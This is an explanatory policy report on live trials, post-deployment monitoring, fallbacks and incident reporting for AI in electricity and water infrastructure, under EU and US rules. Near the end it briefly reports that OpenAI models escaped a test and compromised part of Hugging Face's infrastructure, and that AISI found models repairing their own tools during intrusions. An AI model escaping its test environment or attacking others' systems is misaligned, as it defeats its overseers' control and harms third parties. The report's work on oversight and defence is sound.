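That was a sensible fallback, but it came late. Waymo had already paused freeway rides once in 2026 over safety problems, so either the first repair was incomplete or the company resumed with too little evidence. The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The number of varied closures the cars handle properly would be a useful measure of any correction, whereas a million more miles of open road would add almost no evidence. If the cars handled 300 closures without a mistake, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 1% per closure.

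### The EU's rules for live trials

The EU's AI Act provides two main routes for testing high-risk AI in the real world before it goes on sale or into service. One is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. (This is unrelated to the isolated computer environments that AISI uses.) *Chapter VI* of the Act requires every member state to have a national sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one shared with other countries. The July 2026 amendments postponed this deadline by a year.

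Regulators can suspend a sandbox test, temporarily or permanently, if there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but it still has to pay for damage to other people. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates electricity and gas networks, has run a pilot simulation of a sandbox.

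The other route is a real-world test outside a sandbox. Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires a company to send a test plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. This is a weak safeguard for equipment that could black out a town, especially if the authority has few staff who understand power grids.

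A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first. This limits how long the public is exposed to an unproven system, but it also means the test produces less evidence. The grid controller would have to handle only one or two real emergencies in six months, and a six-month test that began in October would end before summer.

The company must also register the test. Tests of infrastructure AI go into national registers instead of the EU's database, which helps protect sensitive details but makes it harder for operators in other countries to learn from the results. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. If the controller cuts off a district by mistake, staff can reconnect it, but they can't undo the harm to a patient whose medical equipment lost power. This condition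 is therefore much harder for the controller to meet than it would be for the forecasting tool.

Participants must give free and informed consent under Article 61, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces. This works for people who sign up for an app, but it is harder to apply to 30,000 households on the same part of a grid, because the operator can't leave out one household that refuses. The Act defines the people who must consent as those who participate in the test, and whether that includes households that only receive electricity is unclear. The trial is practically impossible if their consent is required, and otherwise the operator needn't ask them.

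The July 2026 amendments added *Article 60a* to the EU AI Act, a separate route for testing AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft. It lets member states allow real-world tests under a plan that the company agrees with the authority, and directs public bodies to remove practical obstacles to using roads and other infrastructure for the tests. It keeps most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent and oversight, but not the one on reversing decisions. This omission is realistic because a collision can't be reversed, but it means the test plan itself has to limit the harm.

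The Act allows real-world trials but doesn't require them, so an operator may go straight from laboratory tests to full use. The main rules for high-risk AI in infrastructure don't apply until 2 December 2027.

### Who bears the risk?

Live trials of infrastructure expose people to a risk they didn't choose, often for the benefit of a company or of future customers. Nolla's patients sign up and give informed consent, but a road worker behind cones on a freeway hasn't agreed to take part, and a water customer usually can't choose another supplier.

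Experts can also be left out. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because physicians were still reviewing every renewal and the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. That answer was fair for the first phase but didn't address the concern about later phases, when the AI would renew prescriptions before any physician had seen them. According to KSL, the state included board members in planning the Nolla pilot.

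Live trials are worthwhile because installing the same system everywhere at once would be much more dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the grid controller has a hidden fault that will cut off every home it controls at some point in its first year. If the operator installs it for all 300,000 homes, the expected number that lose power is 30,000. If the operator first tries it for a year in a district of 3,000 homes, the expected number is 300, and the operator would find any such fault before it could affect anyone else.

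This comparison is convincing only if the operator would otherwise have installed the controller everywhere. The operator could also keep the old relays, which would expose nobody to the new fault. To justify even a small trial, supporters therefore have to show that the controller might do something useful that the relays can't, such as coping with thousands of small solar generators.

When a system offers a real benefit, a staged trial is fairer than either rushing it into use or denying the improvement to everyone. But the 3,000 households in the test district still bear the risk for the other 297,000. The operator should at least tell them, choose a district without a hospital or dialysis clinic, and promise compensation in advance. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) offers a partial model, since it prevents Nolla from using its terms of service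 to escape liability for harm that its AI causes.

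## Monitoring infrastructure AI after deployment

An AI system that has done well in a staged trial can still go wrong later, because the weather, equipment, software and staff all change. To notice problems and respond in time, an operator has to record what the system does, compare it with what should have happened, and have a response ready.

Experts haven't agreed on how to monitor AI systems after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues at CAISI, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that they had no standards to follow, and that it was often unclear what to measure or what to do when monitoring turned up something odd. The study focuses on generative AI and describes these problems without recommending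 solutions. Operators can monitor simpler systems, such as demand forecasters, with statistical methods that factories have used for decades.

### What to record

For the electricity operator's advisory assistant, a useful record of one night might include the following:

| Record | Example | What staff can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The alarms and line loads sent to the assistant | Whether it had the right information |
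| Version | The model, its instructions and its settings | Whether an update came before the trouble |
| Output | A recommendation to move load from line 4 to line 7 | Whether the advice was sound |
| Action | An operator opened a switch at 2:14 a.m. | Whether anyone followed the advice |
| Override | The operator rejected the next recommendation because a crew was working on the line | What the assistant didn't know |
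| Physical result | The load on line 7 rose to 96% of its limit | Whether the advice worked |

CISA and its partner agencies recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs. If the AI uses an operator's login, investigators may be unable to tell whether the AI or the operator opened a breaker. The agencies also tell infrastructure operators to list their AI components and everything that relies on them.

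Collecting the records in one place can be difficult. The assistant's records may be on a supplier's servers, while the breaker's are in the OT network and the operator's reasons are in a paper logbook. If the assistant's clock and the breaker's clock differ by three minutes, the breaker may appear to have opened before the assistant recommended it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even complete logs of inputs, outputs and versions are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from poor supervision. A log may show that an operator approved a recommendation, but not whether she checked the line loads first. Recording how long each approval took would help. But managers should be careful about turning such figures into targets, because operators who are rewarded for overriding the assistant less often may start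 to approve bad advice.

### Four causes of the same error

Suppose the operator's forecasting tool begins to overestimate midday demand. There are at least four possible causes:

| Cause | Example | Best clue | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed data | Households install solar panels | Demand shifts gradually, and independent meters agree | Retrain the tool on recent data |
| Worse performance | A software update contains a mistake | Errors jump on the day of the update, but the inputs look normal | Return to the old version |
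| Attack | An intruder alters meter readings | The readings disagree with an independent meter | Cut the data feed, save the records and call security staff |
| Misuse | Staff use the tool for a district it wasn't built for | Requests fall outside the approved use | Stop that use |

Retraining after an attack would teach the tool the intruder's false readings, so staff should first check a sample of readings against an independent meter.

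These clues aren't proof, because a patient intruder could alter the readings slowly, so that the attack looks like the effect of solar panels, or wait for a software update so that staff blame the supplier. If staff can't determine the cause, they should treat the problem as an attack until they can. For a forecasting tool, this caution causes little disruption, since it means using an older forecasting method for a few hours or days.

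### A drift alarm, step by step

Drift is hard to notice from one day to the next because each error is small. The cumulative sum method adds up small errors until chance is no longer a likely explanation:

$$S(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - m - k\bigr), \qquad \text{alarm when } S(t) > h.$$

Here $x(t)$ is the error on day $t$, in this example the forecast minus the actual midday demand, in megawatts. The average error when the tool is working properly is $m$. The allowance $k$ is the extra error that staff tolerate each day, often half of the smallest lasting change they want to catch. $S(t)$ is the running total, which starts at zero and can't go below it, and $h$ is the total that triggers the alarm.

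Suppose $m = 2$, $k = 5$ and $h = 30$. An error above 7 megawatts then increases the total, and a smaller one reduces it.

| Day | Error $x(t)$ | $x(t) - m - k$ | Total $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −6 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| 7 | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 25 |
| 9 | 17 | 10 | 35 (alarm) |

From day 5 the average error is 14 megawatts, 12 more than normal. An alarm triggered by any single error above 20 megawatts would have missed the change, because no error exceeded 18. If the average error rises by $d$, the running total grows by about $d-k$ a day, where $k$ is the amount subtracted daily, and reaches the alarm threshold $h$ in roughly $h/(d-k)$ days. For a rise of 12, that is between four and five days.

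Lowering $h$ to 20 would have triggered the alarm on day 7, but it would also cause more false alarms. Engineers can choose $h$ by replaying a year of good data and counting the false alarms at each setting. The year should include heatwaves, because the tool may make errors in the same direction for several hot days in a row without any lasting change.

This sum detects only overestimates. To catch underestimates, the operator needs a second sum that adds $m - x(t) - k$ each day. Neither sum is likely to catch an intruder who shifts the average by less than $k$. The monitor can also miss slow drift if staff recalculate $m$ from recent errors every month, because the new $m$ includes the drift. The value of $m$ should come from a period when engineers had checked that the tool was working, which fits CISA's advice to keep a "known good state" for comparison.

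### When results come late

An operator can check a demand forecast the next day, but has to wait a month to check a maintenance model's prediction that a generator will fail in 30 days. If staff replace the part as the model advised, they may never learn whether it would have failed. A study that Rao and colleagues quote describes correct answers after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

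In the meantime, staff can watch the model's inputs and outputs. If it normally flags four generators a month and suddenly flags 15, either the generators or the model has changed. Technicians can often tell which by examining the parts they remove. They should also inspect a few generators the model has not flagged, because otherwise they will discover the faults it missed only when something breaks.

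Real emergencies are too rare to show in time whether an automatic controller is getting worse. Staff can instead disconnect the controller from its switches, send it test signals, and measure whether its responses are becoming slower or less accurate.

### Why most attack alarms are false

As with the transformer detector, most alarms about attacks are false because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that one event in 100,000 on the operator's network is malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

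$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 1\%.$$

If a network records 10 million events a year, 100 of them malicious, and the detector catches 99 of those but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, staff would have to investigate about 28 alarms a day. They would find a genuine one every three or four days.

A detector that caught every attack would barely raise the share of genuine alarms above 1%, because harmless events cause almost all the alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would help much more, making about half of the alarms genuine. CISA and its partners therefore advise operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real problems occur.

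Combining signals is often easier than building a better detector. Suppose a second monitor checks whether commands match a work order, and flags 90% of malicious events and 1% of harmless ones, independently of the first detector. About 89 attacks and 100 harmless events a year would trigger both monitors, so 47% of the joint alarms would be real attacks. But requiring both monitors to flag an event would miss about 11 attacks a year, while the first detector alone missed only one.

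The benefit depends on the detectors making different mistakes. An unscheduled visit by a technician could cause both an unfamiliar login and a command without a work order. If half of the events that falsely trigger the first detector also trigger the second, about 5,000 false joint alarms remain and fewer than 2% of the joint alarms are genuine.

Staff can give single alarms a lower priority instead of discarding them. Two signals together might justify waking an engineer at night, while a single odd login to the billing system could wait until morning. Priority should also depend on the possible harm. A single signal involving the automatic controller deserves an immediate call, even though it will probably be a false alarm, because a real attack there could black out a city.

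Too many alarms can cause accidents. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes or needless shutdowns. Managers can detect alarm fatigue by measuring how long staff take to respond and by occasionally sending a practice alarm. If response times have doubled within a few months, reducing the number of alarms will probably help more than reminding staff again to take them seriously.

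### Limits, authorisation and fallback

In its November 2026 report, GAO offered policymakers 16 options for AI used in cybersecurity. They include requiring a person to authorise the AI's consequential actions, checking its output before and during use, and keeping a fallback for critical functions. Another option would restrict the use of autonomous AI with unpredictable outputs in consequential functions until it has been certified. GAO wrote the options for security software, but most of these ideas also make sense for the operational technology (OT) that runs equipment such as pumps and breakers.

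The automatic controller acts too fast for a person to authorise its actions, so it needs independent safety limits, such as a relay that stops it from disconnecting more than 30,000 homes. The relay should have its own sensor and no network connection that would let an intruder reach it through the AI. CISA and its partners suggest that operators can move from fixed limits to more sophisticated anomaly detection as they gain experience. It would be safer to add anomaly detection and keep the fixed limits as a backstop.

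Human authorisation works for slower decisions if there are enough people to check them. If an AI security tool makes 200 requests a day and each takes three minutes to check, the work takes ten hours, more than one person's shift. The operator could let the tool block a single outside address by itself and require approval only for actions such as isolating a controller. Staffing is already a problem in government offices. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the judgement in its title to an IT official at the US Agriculture Department. A small water utility could easily reach the same conclusion. Limiting what the AI can do would then be more honest than relying on a supervisor who approves everything.

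GAO defines a fallback as an alternative prepared in advance, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures, that keeps a critical function going if the AI fails, becomes unavailable or behaves in unintended ways. The fallback could be the older forecasting method for the forecasting tool, and it is the old relays for the automatic controller. The operator also has to decide beforehand what triggers the switch. For example, forecasters might switch to the old method the same day a drift alarm goes off and need an engineer's approval to switch back.

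A fallback can fail unnoticed because nobody normally uses it. If relays can break at any time and staff test them once a year, a broken relay will go undiscovered for six months on average. Monthly tests cut that to about two weeks. The tests should also check whether the settings still suit the grid, since a relay plan made before solar panels were installed may disconnect a district that now supplies power.

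CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including voltage readings and their own senses. Staff also need to remember the manual procedures. An operator who has run the pumps by hand for one shift a month will be much quicker in an emergency than one who last did it in training three years ago. Running the pumps by hand reduces the efficiency gained from the AI, and managers should include that loss when deciding whether the AI is worth buying.

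### Suppliers' silent changes

A supplier can change a model on its own servers without telling its customers. Participants in the CAISI workshops found it hard to keep up even with announced releases. An operator can use its contract to require notice of changes and the list of software components that CISA and its partners recommend requesting.

Operators can partly check for themselves whether a system has changed by running the same set of old cases through it every week. A typical forecasting tool should give the same answer to the same inputs, so any difference suggests that somebody has changed it. An LLM assistant's answers usually vary, so staff have to compare its success rates instead. A drop from 46 of 50 old storms handled correctly one week to 44 the next could easily be chance, but a drop to 31 almost certainly isn't. This check works only if the supplier lets customers run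 tests and doesn't tune the model to the test cases.

### Privacy

Detailed monitoring data can reveal a lot about people. Electricity readings every few minutes, for example, show when a household is asleep or on holiday. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity could identify its user even if the records don't include a name.

For the forecasting tool, the operator can store district totals and soon delete household readings, but a single tampered meter may not show up in a district total. A reasonable compromise is to keep household readings briefly under tight access controls, and to keep them longer only when an alarm requires an investigation.

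How the operator uses the records also affects the staff. Someone who expects a reprimand for each override may stop overriding bad advice, which would make the AI look better while making it more dangerous. The operator should tell staff what it records and keep routine override data out of performance reviews.

### The EU's monitoring duty

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to monitor its performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must collect and analyse data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the monitoring must also cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. Each provider needs a written monitoring plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three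 months before the main high-risk rules apply to providers of infrastructure AI.

The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties under *Article 26*. The electricity operator would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and pass on relevant information. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove anyone is supervising. It recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, a defined trigger for stepping in and a record of what happened when the AI behaved abnormally.

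If the operator has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must notify the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use of the system. Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines. An operator without a fallback might have to choose between breaking the law and risking a blackout, but Article 26 doesn't mention fallbacks.

*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months is too short for the automatic controller, because the logs would cover very few real emergencies and staff could not use them to compare one winter with the next.

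Providers could help monitor such rare events because they can combine records from many customers. If 20 similar operators each had three emergencies and the AI failed in none of the 60, the upper limit on its failure rate would fall from 63% to about 5%. The grids would have to be similar enough for their records to be combined, and operators would have to share records that reveal their weaknesses.

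## Who tests, who monitors and who reports

Twenty operators can find a rare fault that one operator might miss for years, but only if they share their records. Somebody therefore has to decide who tests an AI system, who monitors it and who must be told when it goes wrong.

### The 2024 division of roles

In its voluntary framework of November 2024, DHS tried to settle who should test, monitor and report. Akin's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) lists cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and civil society among the parties involved. DHS asked cloud companies to watch for suspicious activity on their servers, developers to test models for dangerous abilities, and operators to monitor the AI in their own plants and share the results.

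This division is sensible because each party gets the work it has the best information for. But the framework has lost most of its official backing. According to Alston & Bird, DHS meant it to complement earlier policies, including President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and DHS dismissed the members of its advisory committees the same month. CISA still listed the framework among its partners' publications in September 2025, but it has always been voluntary. A utility would now do better to start with the December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, which is more specific.

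### Four ways to test the same system

| Who tests | Access | Expertise | Independence | Cost | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The whole plant, but rarely the model's inner workings | Knows the plant, often not AI | Low, because it chose the product | High if every operator tests alone | Immediate |
| Vendor | The whole model, but rarely the plant | Knows the product | Low, because it wants to sell | Spread across customers | Can withdraw the product or switch off a hosted service |
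| Independent laboratory or auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Often strong in testing | Good, unless the vendor pays and can go elsewhere | Moderate to high | None |
| Regulator or security agency | Depends on the law or an agreement | Varies, but may include secret intelligence | High towards vendors, lower towards politicians | Taxpayers or fees | Regulators often have it, security agencies seldom do |

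Under the EU's AI Act, the vendor of a grid controller will assess its own product, so an operator that sees "certified" on a product should ask who certified it. According to the July 2026 amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union, biometric systems are the only listed high-risk use that currently involves outside assessors.

Regulators have powers that laboratories lack. In November 2026, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The amended AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office similarly strong powers. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, order access to a system and recover their costs from a company that broke the rules. But these powers mainly cover AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority, which may have far fewer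 specialists, oversees systems such as a dosing controller from an industrial supplier.

Cost is a good reason to combine the arrangements. Suppose a thorough test of a dosing system costs $200,000 and 500 utilities use the system. If each utility pays for its own test, the total is $100 million. If a laboratory tests the system once and each utility spends $5,000 checking it against local sensors and pumps, the total is $2.7 million, or $5,400 per utility. The local check still matters because the laboratory doesn't know about faults in each utility's equipment, such as a sticking valve.

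A utility also has to divide the work among its own staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a code for developers of general-purpose models. The code separates risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a water utility, the board could oversee the risk, the plant manager could own it, engineers could monitor it, and someone who had no part in buying the system could check their work. A utility with five employees will probably have to bring in that last person from outside.

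### A suspected attack, from operator to operator

Suppose the water utility is in the EU and large enough to fall under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. Its AI system sets the chlorine dose. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, an independent analyser shows much less chlorine in the water than the sensor that feeds the AI does.

**The operator** switches to a fixed dose, tests the water, saves the logs and calls the vendor. It has 24 hours to send the national cybersecurity authorities an early warning. A broken sensor could produce the same readings, but the operator doesn't have to prove that anyone attacked it.

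**The vendor** compares the installed software with the version it shipped and finds that an intruder used a flaw in the vendor's remote maintenance program to alter the sensor data. This finding gives the vendor separate reporting deadlines. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72.

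Different regulators want different information about the same event. The drinking-water regulator needs to know whether the water was safe, while the authority for AI products would want to know whether the model should have rejected the false readings.

**The security agency** looks for the same intruder elsewhere. The national response team that receives the vendor's notification normally passes it to its counterparts in every EU country where the vendor sells the product, but may delay this in exceptional circumstances.

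**Other operators** get a warning that does not name the utility. They search their logs for the maintenance program, install the fix and check their sensor readings against independent analysers.

In the United States, a cyber incident might not be reported any further after the utility calls the vendor. The utility might have to report unsafe water, but only federal civilian agencies currently have to report cyber incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

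### Which deadlines are in force?

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of high-risk AI | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No practical effect on infrastructure AI until 2 December 2027 |
| NIS2 Directive | Larger operators in essential sectors | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | In force through national laws |
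| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Operators that governments designate as critical | 24 hours | In force through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, then a final report | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| US CIRCIA | Infrastructure companies that the final rule will define | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom | Not in force at last report (10 November) |

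The July amendments to the AI Act postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but kept 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the reporting duty in Article 73. The most natural reading is that the duty exists from that date but covers no systems until the definition takes effect. Some vendors may never have to report, because systems already on the market by then are exempt.

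Freshfields explains that a provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened, and may send an incomplete report first. That makes the two-day deadline feasible, but it is less clear what the deadline covers. DLA Piper (2025) says that industry has criticised the definition of a serious incident for its vague terms. "Irreversible", for example, might cover a destroyed transformer but not a six-hour blackout in a city.

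The Commission's draft guidance would further limit when the deadline applies. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, infrastructure operators that already report under NIS2 would report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes the same treatment for operators under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. But the Commission's other draft, on classification, treats infrastructure AI as high-risk only at operators designated under that directive. If both drafts stand, the special deadline for infrastructure will apply to almost no operators.

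Vendors would arguably still be covered, because the Act's exception is for *providers* with equivalent reporting duties, and many vendors have none under NIS2. Even without the two-day deadline, the cybersecurity authorities would hear about a disruption within 24 hours. The main drawback would be that the authority responsible for AI might not hear about it at all.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 its models escaped a test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

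The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which is now more than a year late. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino. Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) notes that the 72-hour and 24-hour reporting limits are in the statute. The White House can therefore narrow the list of companies that must report, but it can't give them more time to report.

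### Turning one utility's incident into another's test

A warning that "hackers are targeting water utilities" gives an engineer little to do. A useful report says which data the intruder changed, how the AI responded and what gave the intruder away. Other operators can then test for the same problem and monitor for it. After the chlorine incident, they might receive this:

| Finding | New test case | New monitoring rule |
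|---|---|---|
| The sensor reading rose slowly while the real chlorine level fell | Replay a month of local data with the same false rise | Raise an alarm if the sensor and the analyser disagree for 15 minutes |
| The intruder used the vendor's maintenance account | Check that this account can't change the dosing limits | Flag any vendor login without a work order |
| The AI kept lowering the dose | Check that a separate limit stops it | Call an engineer whenever the dose reaches that limit |

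The vendor should run the first test on every later version of the software, since an update could bring the weakness back. Utilities should also report their results. If 30 of them try the 15-minute rule and get a false alarm every night, whoever wrote the rule needs to know.

Government testing can supply cases before anyone suffers an attack. For example, when AISI finds that models have learned to repair their own tools during an intrusion, defenders can stop assuming that a failed first attempt means the intruder has gone. Testers would need to write a version of their reports for operators that leaves out the attack methods.

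CISA's new reporting form of 9 November 2026 is a useful step. Mascellino reports that it collects more detail and describes attackers' behaviour in MITRE ATT&CK terms, so that analysts can connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. None of the changes he describes concerns AI. A few extra questions would help, such as whether the incident affected an AI system, which version was running and whether anyone had noticed odd output beforehand.

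### Why incidents go unreported

At a small utility, the person who would fill in the incident report is often the one trying to get the pumps running, so a 24-hour deadline is reasonable for a phone call but not for a forensic report.

A utility that admits its AI added too little treatment chemical to the water may give customers evidence to use in a lawsuit. Voluntary reports to CISA can qualify for protection from public disclosure. CIRCIA also bars lawsuits based solely on filing a report, but customers could still sue over the undertreated water.

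Vendors don't want rivals to learn how their models work, and operators don't want to publish their weaknesses. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* suggests that details that make a report useful may also be ones that grid security rules require operators to protect. Sharing a test case instead of the model or the network plan avoids much of this problem.

**Duplicate reports.** GAO counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies in July 2026. That total overstates the burden, since only two of the 19 energy regulations require incident reports, though energy companies also face rules written for other sectors. In September, GAO published the views of six industry representatives, all of whose sectors complained of duplication or conflict. Ampyx Cyber notes that no municipal utility took part. Electricity companies can already use one Department of Energy form for both energy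 reports, which partly remedies the problem. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, says "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting CIRCIA around existing rules, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

Incident reports are useful only if CISA has enough staff to read them. Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* records companies' warnings that the agency's proposed definition would flood it with reports of minor incidents. The companies had an interest in saying so, but the danger is real. In September, Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026) reported that the agency was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild its core teams.

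### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Once a defender fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it, so defenders need help with finding flaws more than with exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) concluded that the model was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

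The head start also lasted only two months, until Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards, on 9 June. A large software company can fix many flaws in that time, but a water utility that updates its controllers during an annual shutdown would still be running the old versions. Early access would help such a utility more if the programme also paid someone to install the fixes.

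### Help for water utilities

Johnson (2026) explains in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that sectors the US government designates as critical, such as water, can use federal services, often for free, including help with incidents, security software and threat intelligence. DEF CON Franklin, a project that grew out of a hacking conference in 2024, matches volunteer security specialists with small water utilities.

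A free scan can show a utility that its controller is on the internet, but someone still has to take it off. Sharing staff may be the most practical answer. If 15 utilities share an engineer who costs $150,000 a year, each pays $10,000 and gets about 15 working days. That is enough time to check the controllers, test the fallback and make the first call to the authorities after an incident, but the group would have to buy overnight network monitoring as a service.

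Britain has the same problem. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to AI that can find old weaknesses, and calls for urgent investment.

### Should AI be a critical sector?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group, proposed in August 2026 that the government designate AI itself as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency for its cybersecurity. The sector would include frontier models, their weights, data centres and specialised chips. The group argues that one attack could spread through several other sectors because so many of them rely on a few models. It prefers CISA because the agency already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that cross sectors.

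Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to gain the status eventually, perhaps within an existing sector such as IT. But he predicted a fight over who would lead, and noted that the space and cloud industries have made similar requests.

There is a good case for protecting the large AI companies' data centres and model weights, but the proposal would do less for the water utility. It covers organisations whose "primary purpose" is AI, which would probably exclude a pump manufacturer that adds a model to its controllers. Designation as critical infrastructure also guarantees less protection than it seems to. Water has had that status for years, and hackers still targeted more than 100 systems in one month. CISA would also become responsible for some of the world's richest companies while it still had vacancies to fill.

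### Binding rules or voluntary arrangements?

The best argument for compulsory reporting is that an agency needs several reports to see a pattern. Suppose an intruder attacks 12 utilities and each reports independently with probability $r$. The chance that the agency receives at least two reports is

$$1-(1-r)^{12}-12r(1-r)^{11}.$$

The chance is 34% if one victim in ten reports voluntarily, and more than 99.9% if a legal duty raises that to six in ten. Binding rules also help small customers, because a vendor may ignore a town's request for test results but can't ignore a regulator's.

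Supporters of voluntary arrangements reply that people who fear punishment disclose as little as possible. Ampyx Cyber's figures for the electricity sector give this argument some support. Under a compulsory standard, grid companies filed only 16 reports in four years, and none described an incident serious enough to meet the standard's main definition. The low count may reflect a lack of serious incidents, or a high reporting threshold and cautious lawyers. Voluntary guidance can also change within weeks, while CIRCIA has taken more than four years.

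These arguments support different rules for different kinds of information, as in American aviation. Airlines must report accidents, while pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. Infrastructure operators could be required to file a short report within a day or two of any serious incident that involves AI, and could share near misses and detailed logs through a protected voluntary channel. Testing should be compulsory where AI can injure people or cut off a service, and the vendor should pay for most of it. A utility with five employees would then have to make one phone call after a serious incident, keep its logs and know how to run the pumps without the AI.
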